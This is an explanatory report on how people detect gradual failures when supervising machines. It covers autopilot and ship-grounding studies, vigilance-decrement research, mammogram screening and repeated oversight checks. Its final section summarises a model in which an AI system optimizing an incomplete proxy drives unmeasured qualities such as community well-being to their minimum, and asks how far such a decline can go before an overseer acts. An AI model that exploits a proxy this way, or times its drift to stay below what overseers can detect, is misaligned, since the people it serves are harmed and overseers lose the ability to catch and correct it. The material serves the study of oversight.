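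People did much worse in a virtual-reality experiment in which they decided for themselves how long to watch. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) asked 20 students to watch a robot arm sort objects into two bins. The robot sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of them correctly. Each student pressed a button when they felt sure of that level, and the robot then either stayed at it or jumped to one of the others. The student pressed a button again when they noticed a change and once more when they were confident of the new level, then said whether reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

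Students gave the right answer in 67% of trials with a 50-point change and 48% of trials with a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36% of the time, so in most of those trials they reported a change that had not happened. They decided after watching a median of five to seven objects. The size of the change did not clearly affect how long they watched.

Furuya and colleagues compare the students with a rule that classifies a robot as having improved from 50% if it sorts at least four of six objects correctly. The rule detects an improvement to 75% in 83% of cases, while students detected it in 50%. But the comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because a robot still at 50% also meets the threshold 34% of the time.

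A fairer benchmark scores the rule on all three possibilities. For a robot that started at 50%, the best rule for six objects is to answer "down" after two successes or fewer, "same" after exactly three and "up" after four or more. Its accuracy averages 66% over the three possibilities, compared with 40% for the students and 33% for random answers. Since even the best rule is wrong 34% of the time, somewhat more than half of the students' 60% error rate was unavoidable with so little evidence. The rest may have come from misremembering what they saw, or from a poor idea of the robot's initial reliability, since they also chose how long to watch before the change.

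The students had too little evidence partly because they chose to stop watching early. Those who watched for longer tended to be right more often. For a robot that improved from 50% to 75%, an ideal observer would need to see about 35 objects to reach odds of 100 to 1. At four seconds per object, that takes a little over two minutes, but the typical student felt confident after less than half a minute.

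## How late do people catch slow failures in machines they supervise?

An aircraft's instruments show its bank, pitch and position continuously, so a pilot supervising an autopilot can see evidence of a failure build up within seconds, without having to infer the autopilot's reliability from scattered errors. Even so, pilots sometimes take minutes to notice a failure. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviewed research on the problem since the 1960s and called the comparisons between manual and automatic control sparse and contradictory.

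### Slow and fast autopilot failures

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, gave 24 pilots several autopilot failures in a simulated light aircraft. In the most obvious one, a motor drove the roll controls to their limit and the aircraft rolled at 12 to 15 degrees per second. Every pilot responded in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds. In a slow failure, the attitude indicator drifted until it showed a right bank of 25 to 30 degrees in level flight. The autopilot relied on this instrument, so it banked the aircraft to the left. Pilots took 12.7 to 263 seconds to recognise the general problem, with a median of 35. The aircraft reached an average maximum bank of 48 degrees, compared with 38 in the fast failure.

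These times exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they measure a first response in one case and a first diagnosis in the other. After the indicator failed, pilots took an average of 22 seconds to level the wings again but 49 seconds to recognise the problem, so many must have corrected the bank before they knew its cause. The pilots could also see a faint horizon between two layers of cloud, which a pilot inside a cloud could not.

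The false attitude indicator probably mattered more than the slowness of the failure. In an earlier study with 29 pilots, Beringer and Harris left the attitude indicator working. The table shows the results for pilots who simply disconnected the autopilot when they noticed a problem. The last column is the rate multiplied by the time.

| Failure | Average time to disconnect | Rotation by then |
|---|---|---|
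| Roll at 6 degrees per second | 5.9 s | 35 degrees |
| Roll at 1 degree per second | 11.7 s | 12 degrees |
| Pitch at 0.2 degrees per second | 17.7 s | 3.5 degrees |

Pilots took longer to react to the slower roll, but the aircraft had rolled less by the time they did. Seashore found the same pattern with pressure on the finger. When the attitude indicator drifts, pilots can no longer rely on it to show rolls they cannot feel.

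Many pilots in the earlier study did not disconnect the autopilot immediately. Some held the controls against it while they tried to work out what was wrong, and in the slow roll failure these pilots took an average of 37 seconds to disconnect. One strategy was to "fly through mild failures; disconnect for severe failures". A late disconnection can therefore reflect a high threshold for acting rather than a failure to notice the problem. But three pilots in the slow pitch failure flew by hand against the autopilot and never diagnosed the fault.

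An autopilot can also hide a failure by compensating for it. In the most dangerous failure, the trim, which holds the nose up or down without effort from the pilot, ran steadily towards nose-down. The autopilot counteracted it at first, so the aircraft stayed nearly level while the imbalance grew. Half of the pilots responded within about 6 seconds, yet 13 of the 24 flights ended in excessive speed or a likely crash. (The real autopilot disconnects itself in this situation, but the simulated one did not.)

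### When an autopilot silently stops working

Some failures are harder to notice than a slow drift. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) had 18 airline pilots supervise landing approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. In some approaches, the autopilot slowly pitched or rolled the aircraft off its path, at about 0.25 to 0.3 degrees per second. In others, it stopped responding. A failure counted as missed if the pilot had not responded within 30 seconds.

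| Warning system | Slow drifts missed | Silent stops missed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal instruments only | 2 of 72 | 21 of 72 |
| Caution light added | 2 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| Caution light and a panel naming the fault | 1 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Total | 5 of 216 | 39 of 216 |

With normal instruments only, pilots responded to a slow drift after an average of 7.2 seconds and to a silent stop after an average of 15.7 seconds.

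During the slow drift, the control column or wheel moved when it should not have, and the aircraft visibly tilted. After a silent stop, the aircraft carried on as before until wind or turbulence pushed it off course. The pilot then had to notice a missing correction among small errors that came and went constantly. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that pilots find it much harder to detect a missing control action than an abnormal one.

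After the silent stop, the aircraft also drifted gradually off its path. But this drift was almost zero at first and depended on the wind, whereas the pilot could see signs of the other failure from the start. The results therefore show that it matters whether a failure produces an unusual event, not that drift is easy to detect. For example, a search service whose index stopped updating would look normal that day, but its results would become more outdated each week.

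These pilots were also unusually alert, because nearly every approach contained a failure. Pilots who hardly ever see one would probably miss more.

The caution light on its own helped little. Misses of silent stops fell from 21 to 16, but false alarms rose from 2 to 4 and incorrect responses from 3 to 4. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some pilots were guessing. In the researchers' words, the light "simply told them to 'worry'". With the panel that named the fault, pilots responded to silent stops in 8.4 seconds, including a 5-second delay from the simulated warning system.

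### Gai and Curry's model of a human monitor

In the 1970s, Eliezer Gai and Renwick Curry at MIT developed a mathematical model of someone watching an instrument for failures. *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975) describes it in two stages.

In the first stage, the monitor predicts the next reading from the previous ones. The model makes this prediction with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The prediction error e is the actual reading minus the predicted one, in units of its normal standard deviation. While the machine works properly, these errors average zero.

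In the second stage, the monitor adds up the errors:

S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + e(n) − θ/2)

Here, S(n) is the total after n readings, and θ is the average error the monitor expects from a failure. Subtracting θ/2 stops ordinary errors from building up, and the total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, as in CUSUM. The monitor reports a failure when the total reaches a limit. A second total does the same for errors in the opposite direction.

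As an illustration, suppose that θ is 1 and the limit is 5. If the monitor's predictions do not adapt to the failure, the model gives roughly these results:

| Change in the average error | Readings until a report | Average error by then |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 0 |
| Sudden step of 0.5 | 38 | 0.5 |
| Sudden step of 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Sudden step of 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ramp of 0.1 per reading | about 12 | about 1.2 |
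| Ramp of 0.01 per reading | about 60 | about 0.6 |

People therefore detect large steps much faster than small ones. They take longer to detect a slower ramp, but it has changed less by the time they report it, as with the slow rolls. The model may also explain why pilots missed silent stops, since the prediction errors stay small until the wind disturbs the aircraft.

The ramp results depend on the monitor keeping the old idea of normal. If the monitor's predictions follow the ramp, the errors stay near zero and their total never grows. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) similarly expect the chance of detecting failures in general to rise as evidence accumulates, then decline as the person's reference for what is normal starts to move, over seconds, to include the failure.

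Gai tested the model on two graduate students from the same laboratory. They watched a bar move randomly around a line and pressed a button when its average position shifted, either suddenly (a step) or gradually (a ramp). The accumulated error explained their responses better than a single large error, which Gai had first assumed was the trigger. The error just before a response had no particular size. Gai found that the model predicted performance well for simple processes and fitted the results well when people monitored a simulated automatic landing.

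This support is limited because the students knew that every trial contained exactly one change, and each test involved very few people. For trials that ended after 10 seconds, Gai also assumed that people accept more false alarms as time runs out, and chose the formula for this effect that best fitted the responses.

Other models can fit such data too. In *A Model of Human Event Detection in Multiple Process Monitoring Situations*, Greenstein and Rouse asked eight people to watch nine graphs for disturbances that grew over time. Their model uses features such as large jumps and reversals, and does not require a description of how the process normally behaves. With three settings adjusted for each person, it closely matched most people's results. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people add up prediction errors as Gai describes.

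### Does steering by hand help?

Someone who steers a machine might notice a failure sooner than someone who only watches, or might be too busy to notice it. Early experiments supported both views. In one by Laurence Young, people who only watched a control system took two to five times as long to detect changes in it as people who steered. But when Ephrath and Curry tested 15 professional pilots on simulated landings without visibility, the pilots were slower to detect a failure in whichever direction they were controlling by hand. According to Gawron, the pilots missed failures only under manual control.

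Wickens and Kessel gave reasons to expect either result. People who steer can compare what they have just done with what the machine does, and they can feel in their hands when they have to steer differently. But steering takes attention, and a skilled person may compensate for a failure so well that no error appears on the screen.

In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, five student pilots either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do so. Now and then the cursor began to respond sluggishly, as if it had become heavier, and the students had six seconds to report the change by pulling a trigger. All five responded faster when steering. Wickens and Kessel judged that steering made them only slightly less accurate, and concluded that it was generally better for detection.

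The published detection rates make that conclusion look doubtful. The five students responded faster when steering, but they caught an average of only 48% of the failures, compared with 69% when watching. False alarm rates were similar, at 12% of the six-second intervals without a failure when steering and 14% when watching. However, Gawron reports that later experiments by the same team found steering to be both faster and more accurate. One of them also tested whether the feel of the joystick was responsible. The team expected detection to get worse when they removed the joystick's resistance, but it did not.

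To reconcile the results, William Rouse proposed in 1981 that steering helps if it provides direct cues to the failure and leaves people enough attention to use them. Otherwise, it just takes attention away from monitoring. This is plausible, because following a target with a cursor is much easier than landing an airliner in gusty wind. The failures also differed. Wickens and Kessel changed how the system responded to steering, which a person who steers can feel, whereas Ephrath and Curry pushed the aircraft off its path, which anyone with time to look can see on the instruments.

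*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested gradual failures with 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. In one scenario, an engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and slowly made the nose rise, and no instrument displayed the problem directly.

| | On autopilot | By hand |
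|---|---|---|
| Engine failure, average time to notice | 20.4 s | 20.8 s |
| Icing, average time to notice | 77.7 s | 69.8 s |
| Pilots who noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The eight-second difference for icing fell just short of statistical significance, but the pattern fits Rouse's proposal. A gauge showed the engine losing power, and 13 pilots noticed the problem from the gauge when on autopilot, compared with 7 when flying by hand. Flying by hand gave no overall advantage in detecting the power loss. Icing had no gauge, but pilots flying by hand could notice that they kept having to push the nose down.

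Two of those pilots still noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall. Van den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that the pilots had been correcting for the ice without realising it. A person who is steering can therefore compensate for a gradual failure without noticing it.

As the autopilot compensated for the icing, it moved the control column. The 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the problem an average of 23 seconds earlier than the other seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those 13 may have been more careful in general. But if the contact itself helped, a supervisor could get some of the benefit of steering without having to steer.

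### Complacency about reliable machines

In this field, complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Gawron summarises an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy, Mouloua and Hilburn (1996) in which participants steered and managed fuel by hand while either looking after the engines themselves or supervising an automated system that did so. They caught 70% of engine malfunctions when looking after the engines themselves but less than 40% when supervising. Pilots did somewhat better than other participants but still caught less than 60%. In a related experiment, people missed more of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

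These figures show that people often fail as a backup for automation when they are busy with other tasks, but not that they check less than they should. Someone with three tasks, one of which is monitoring a machine that almost never fails, has good reason to spend more time on the other two. To establish complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should check, given the machine's reliability and how much harm a miss would cause.

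Without false alarm rates, the figures also cannot rule out a more cautious response criterion, as may have happened with Tan's more reliable inspector.

Automation does not always make people less observant. In the 2025 experiment, it apparently gave pilots more time to watch the engine gauge.

People may also defer to a machine even when they are paying attention. Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults on a ship. One required the student to enter readings, while the other did the whole diagnosis. Gawron reports that both systems gave the same advice but that students took more incorrect actions with the fully automated one.

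### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about midday (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known position and the ship's speed and heading. The autopilot did not detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

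The ship ran aground at about 10:25 p.m. the next day, some 33 hours after the cable had come loose. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

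The accident combined a silent stop with a slow drift. The autopilot kept steering smoothly while the ship moved off its route at an average of half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to see on the open sea.

The autopilot did have an alarm for position errors. It calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and, according to NTSB investigators, would sound a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too. Neither calculation accounted for wind or current, so the two positions continued to agree while the ship drifted. In terms of Gai's model, the prediction error stayed near zero because the prediction and the reading contained the same mistake.

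The crew had other chances to notice. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* mentions a brief alarm when the antenna failed, which the crew missed while busy leaving harbour, and a small "DR" on the display afterwards. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system. At the average rate of drift, checking against it would have shown a gap of about a mile after two hours and about 10 miles by the next morning.

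More obvious signs appeared on the last evening. The trade magazine Professional Mariner reports that a lookout saw high red lights, but nobody told the master. The master asked whether the officers had sighted an expected buoy, and after they said yes, checked the chart and the planned track on the radar and left the bridge. Later, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", a sign of shallow water, and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing.

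By then the ship was so far west of its route that the buoy could not have been where the officers expected it. According to the NTSB, the second officer had not seen the buoy. He reported it anyway because the GPS showed the ship on track, and he thought the radar might have missed it.

This officer had clear enough evidence that something was wrong, but he treated the GPS position as the standard and explained away whatever disagreed with it. The GPS position was wrong. Soon after the lookout's report, the ship lurched and heeled, and the master hurried back to the bridge. The radar showed the coast of Nantucket, about 10 miles to the northwest, only after someone increased its range.

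## How does detection change during a long watch?

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to notice that the ship was off course. More time does not always help, because people who watch for rare signals tend to catch fewer of them as the watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

Research on how detection changes during a long watch began in the Second World War with British radar operators who searched for German submarines from aircraft. The US National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes them as well trained and obviously motivated, yet they missed more and more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

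In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, observers watched a hand that moved around a dial in equal jumps, except that twelve times in each half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance. Observers had to report these double jumps, and they caught about 84% in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. In two other early studies with about 30 signals an hour, detection fell from around 70% to just over 50% in 80 to 120 minutes. Across many experiments, at least half of the decline happened in the first 15 minutes, and detection stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes.

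Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in detection by telephoning the observer partway through the watch, but urging observers to pay close attention made no difference. A phone call does not rest the eyes, so tired eyes are unlikely to explain the decline.

### Three ways to miss more signals

An observer may miss more signals as a watch goes on because their sensitivity falls, their response criterion becomes stricter or they have more frequent lapses. During a lapse, the observer briefly stops processing the display, perhaps because of a daydream or a few seconds of sleep.

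Gyles and colleagues combine all three in one equation for the chance that an observer reports a signal:

P(report) = (1 − L) · Φ((x − k) / s) + L · g

Here, x is the signal strength, k is the criterion, and s is the amount of noise in the observer's perception, so a larger s means lower sensitivity. Φ is the cumulative normal curve. L is the chance of a lapse, and g is how often an observer who lapses guesses that a signal is present.

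The table gives the chance of a report for invented values. At the start of the watch, k is 2, s is 1 and there are no lapses. The four signal strengths are 0, 2, 3 and 6.

| | No signal | Weak signal | Clear signal | Unmistakable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Stricter criterion (k = 3) | 0.1% | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| Lower sensitivity (s = 2) | 16% | 50% | 69% | 98% |
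| Lapses 20% of the time, no guesses | 2% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| Lapses 20% of the time, half with a guess of "signal" | 12% | 50% | 77% | 90% |

Only lapses lower the ceiling of the psychometric function, so only they make an observer miss many signals that nobody could mistake.

Most vigilance experiments use signals of a single strength, so they produce only a hit rate and a false alarm rate. If an experiment used only the clear signals, d′ would be 3.0 and c would be 0.5 at the start of the watch. If the observer then began to lapse, and never guessed during a lapse, the hit rate would fall to 67% and the false alarm rate to 1.8%, which gives a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.8. A researcher would conclude that the observer had become less sensitive and more cautious, although neither had happened.

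### Early evidence for lower sensitivity

Two teams applied signal detection theory to the problem in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions, according to Klein and Feltmate's historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor asked people to watch a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses, and found that sensitivity (d′) fell.

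In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In one of his experiments, people heard a sound either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and listened for one that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would with a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the usual loudness at the faster pace.

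In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that measured sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. They concluded that the loss was real and much more common than researchers had believed. But lapses can produce a measured loss, as in the example above, and averaging many studies does not remove an error that most of them share.

### What the psychometric curves show

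Researchers can separate the explanations by varying the strength of the signals and fitting a psychometric function to each part of the watch. McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, did this with 99 people, who judged for 20 minutes whether the gap between two dots was larger than a set size. Four minutes of such a task contain too few signals to fit a curve for each person, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across people. Between the first and last four minutes, the criterion became stricter, lapses became more common and sensitivity fell. The final report, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, appeared in 2021.

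Later studies mostly confirmed the first two changes but not the third. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed data from 553 people who had watched for an arrow slightly above or below its usual position. The participants' criterion and lapse rate changed clearly, but their sensitivity did not.

The reanalysis also suggests why McCarley and Yamani found a loss. Their participants had to remember how large a gap counted as a signal, and this memory may have become less precise during the watch while their perception stayed as good as before. This would also fit Parasuraman's result, since the people whose sensitivity fell were relying on a remembered loudness.

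In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023) found that all three measures changed during the watch in two online experiments with 102 and 192 people. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the vigilance decrement to bias and lapses in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. The strictest test is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 people judged gaps between dots 40 times a minute against moving visual noise. The noise and fast pace were chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the researchers found decisive evidence against such a loss. They traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to an error in that study's statistical model.

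McCarley and Yamani worked on several of these studies, so the results are not fully independent. A different group did the analysis of 553 people, which makes it especially useful.

Lapses can become more common without greatly reducing detection. Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, they saw four numbers and pressed a key if the numbers seemed to come from a set with a higher average, which stood for malicious activity. Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and the share of lapses on which people guessed "malicious" fell from 70% to 56%. At these rates, the chance of reporting an unmistakable attack would fall only from 98.5% to 96.9%. People also became slightly better at judging the averages, which partly offset the effect of the lapses. The detection rate fell by one percentage point, which could be chance.

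### The measurement dispute

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are already too rare to fall much further.

A popular measure called A′ makes this mistake easy. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

A′ = 1/2 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

In the table of invented values, a stricter criterion lowers the hit rate (H) for clear signals from 84% to 50% and the false-alarm rate (F) from 2.3% to 0.13%. The sensitivity measure A′ falls from 0.95 to 0.87, even though the observer's true sensitivity is the same. Klein and Feltmate's own earlier experiment had found a much smaller fall in A′, from 0.905 to 0.886. They now qualify that result, partly because another team found a decline only in people who made almost no false alarms from the start.

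Thomson's team also ran an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted responses to all the words. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

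Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek*, replied that Thomson's team had misread earlier research, used an unsuitable task, and neglected work on expectations and on differences between people. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's team ignored much of the literature. They argue that lapses and very low false alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not, but that this does not justify rejecting every reported loss.

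More recently, Skinner and Giesbrecht have pointed out another problem with some common tasks. If observers press a key only when they see a signal, the researcher cannot tell a decision of "no signal" from a failure to respond. Giesbrecht and co-workers tried to fix this in another experiment by requiring an answer every time. The criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not change. Observers increasingly failed to answer as time went on, but this did not explain the change in criterion.

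Some recent evidence still suggests a loss of sensitivity. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes when people received no feedback on their performance, and by 0.40 when they did. These falls are substantial, but the researchers calculated d′ from hits and false alarms alone, so lapses could account for part of them. The evidence as a whole suggests that a stricter criterion is the most common cause of the decrement and that lapses usually add to it. A true loss of sensitivity is possible, most plausibly when people must compare fast-moving events with a remembered standard.

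### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the beginning of a watch. In the best-known demonstration of this low-prevalence effect (Wolfe et al., 2005), people searching pictures missed about 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and about 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory shows why a sensible observer might do this. If a share p of the items are targets, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

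c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For an observer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

| Share of items that are targets | Best criterion (c) | Targets caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

In the last row, the observer misses nine out of ten targets but still makes the fewest total errors possible. Among 1,000 items, the observer would make about 9 misses and hardly any false alarms. User A in the earlier example, with a c of 0, missed only about 2 of 10 slowed pages but raised 158 false alarms. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, the best criterion is much less strict.

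In Wolfe's multiple-decision model, people also stop searching each picture sooner when targets are rare, so they may never look at the part that contains the target.

Rarity may explain much of the vigilance decrement too. In 1978, Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people began by reporting more signals than there were, then reduced their reports towards the true number. Experimenters often lead people to expect too many signals. In the network experiment by Gyles and colleagues, for example, half of the practice trials contained an attack, compared with a fifth of the real ones. People who learn during the watch that signals are rarer than they expected have a good reason to become stricter about what they report.

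### A million mammograms

The largest test outside the laboratory was in breast screening. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). They usually work through batches of a few dozen women in the same order. If both become less vigilant towards the end of a batch, they will tend to miss cancers in the same women.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the second reader should go through the batch in reverse. A computer randomly assigned 37,688 batches at 46 screening centres to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The 360 readers knew which way they were reading but not which group a batch belonged to.

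| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers had hoped to detect one more cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points. In most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed that decision.

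Individual readers' records are more informative about vigilance. Between the 1st and the 40th woman in a batch, the cancer detection rate barely changed, but the share of women a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. That is 18 fewer recalls per 1,000 women, with no clear drop in the number of cancers detected, which was roughly 9 per 1,000. Readers apparently became less willing to recall women over doubtful images that very rarely showed cancer.

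A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could have missed a decrement that develops later. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore treated batches that a reader had done without a break of 20 minutes or more as one session. They also counted cancers that doctors found within three years of a clear result. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The researchers found no significant change in cancer detection, even after more than two hours for most readers.

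A small decline remains possible. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). This compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 women, which could be chance. A study of 610,104 women in Norway found a statistically significant fall of 5% per 100 women. The two estimates are nearly the same, although the English researchers contrast their result with the Norwegian one. Both are much smaller than the fall in Mackworth's test, where detection dropped by about 12% of its initial level after half an hour.

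### Does the laboratory exaggerate the problem?

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that researchers cause the vigilance decrement through the conditions they create to measure it. Mackworth's observers had one brief chance to see each double jump and could not control the pace. By contrast, people who read mammograms can look at each image for as long as they need and choose when to rest. They also know that a miss could lead to someone's death, whereas participants in an experiment know that a miss will harm no one.

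Other field studies give mixed results. A brief wartime report found that radar operators' performance dropped after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 when they searched for aircraft. A later study of 16 radar operators, with simulated aircraft mixed into live traffic, found no decline over time. At an airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Detection showed some sign of declining over time when bags arrived quickly, which supports the idea that pace matters.

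Tiredness over a whole working day may be a different problem. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading of an image and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts. Neither study randomly assigned the cases, so harder cases late in a shift could explain part of the increase.

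The mammogram results do not transfer directly to other kinds of oversight. Expert screening readers examine mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year and make a deliberate decision about every image. Someone who supervises a machine may have to notice a brief event at an unpredictable moment, as in the clock test. But the results undermine the general claim that people cannot watch carefully for more than half an hour.

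### Ten looks at a slow decline

A watch lasts minutes or hours, while the search service in the earlier example declines over a year. Its overseer can therefore look many times. If each look has a 30% chance of catching the decline, and the looks are independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is

(1 − 0.3)^10 = 0.028

or 2.8%. Even an unreliable observer would almost certainly catch it, and the decline would also grow between looks, which should help.

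Checking repeatedly protects well against lapses in attention, because a lapse on one day does not make a lapse on the next much more likely. If the overseer would see the decline whenever they were paying attention, and had a 7% chance of lapsing at each check, they would almost never lapse ten times in a row.

They help much less against a strict criterion, because the overseer applies the same criterion on every look. In the next table, each look starts with a 30% chance of catching the decline and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the criterion then becomes stricter. The last row shifts it by 1.8 standard deviations, the average for rare targets in the review by Caruso and colleagues.

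| Criterion | Catches the decline on one look | Misses it on all ten looks | At least one false alarm in ten looks if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 2.8% | 40% |
| Stricter by 1 standard deviation | 6.4% | 52% | 4% |
| Stricter by 1.8 standard deviations | 1.0% | 90% | 0.3% |

The last column shows why an overseer might adopt a stricter criterion. Someone who looks often and keeps the original one will raise a false alarm in two out of every five series of ten looks, and colleagues may soon start to ignore the alarms.

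An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose half of all overseers catch the decline on 55% of looks and the other half, who are stricter, on 5%. The average is still 30%, but the chance that a randomly chosen overseer misses the decline ten times is

(0.45^10 + 0.95^10) / 2 = 0.30

or 30%, about eleven times the figure for independent looks. Nearly all of those misses come from the strict half. A first miss makes it more likely that the overseer is one of them, so the chance that the second look succeeds falls from 30% to 21%.

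Time between looks may not fully restore the original criterion. Mammogram readers recalled about 5% of cases at the start of the day and about 4.7% when they resumed after a break of at least 20 minutes, so these breaks reset the criterion only partly. Several vigilance experiments found that people who first practised with frequent signals detected more in later sessions than people who practised with rare ones, regardless of how common signals were in those later sessions. An overseer who has checked a healthy service every week for a year has had a lot of practice with rare signals.

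Repeated looks can also miss the same change for reasons unrelated to the criterion, for example if the observer always compares the service only with its state the week before.

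## How far can an unmeasured quality fall before an overseer acts?

Someone who compares a service only with its state at the last review can miss a gradual decline at every review. The harm depends partly on what the service gains in exchange. A video site that shows less varied content may earn more from advertising, and the trade may be worthwhile up to a point. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such trades mathematically. Its overseer has perfect perception, but the model is simple enough to show what happens when the overseer has a detection threshold instead.

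### Why the omitted qualities fall

In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a limited resource prevents them from having as much of everything as they want. The person gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value.

If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum (Theorem 1). If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a measured attribute, and score higher, so that state would not be final.

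That final state need not be bad, because the minimum may be tolerable. Under Theorem 2, it will be bad if, loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute gives diminishing returns on the resource it uses and some technical conditions are met. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimization eventually lowers the person's well-being below any given level.

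Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system that has four attributes:

- A: advertising revenue
- B: quality of engagement
- C: diversity of content
- D: well-being of the community

The person's utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model requires that A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only A and B in the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

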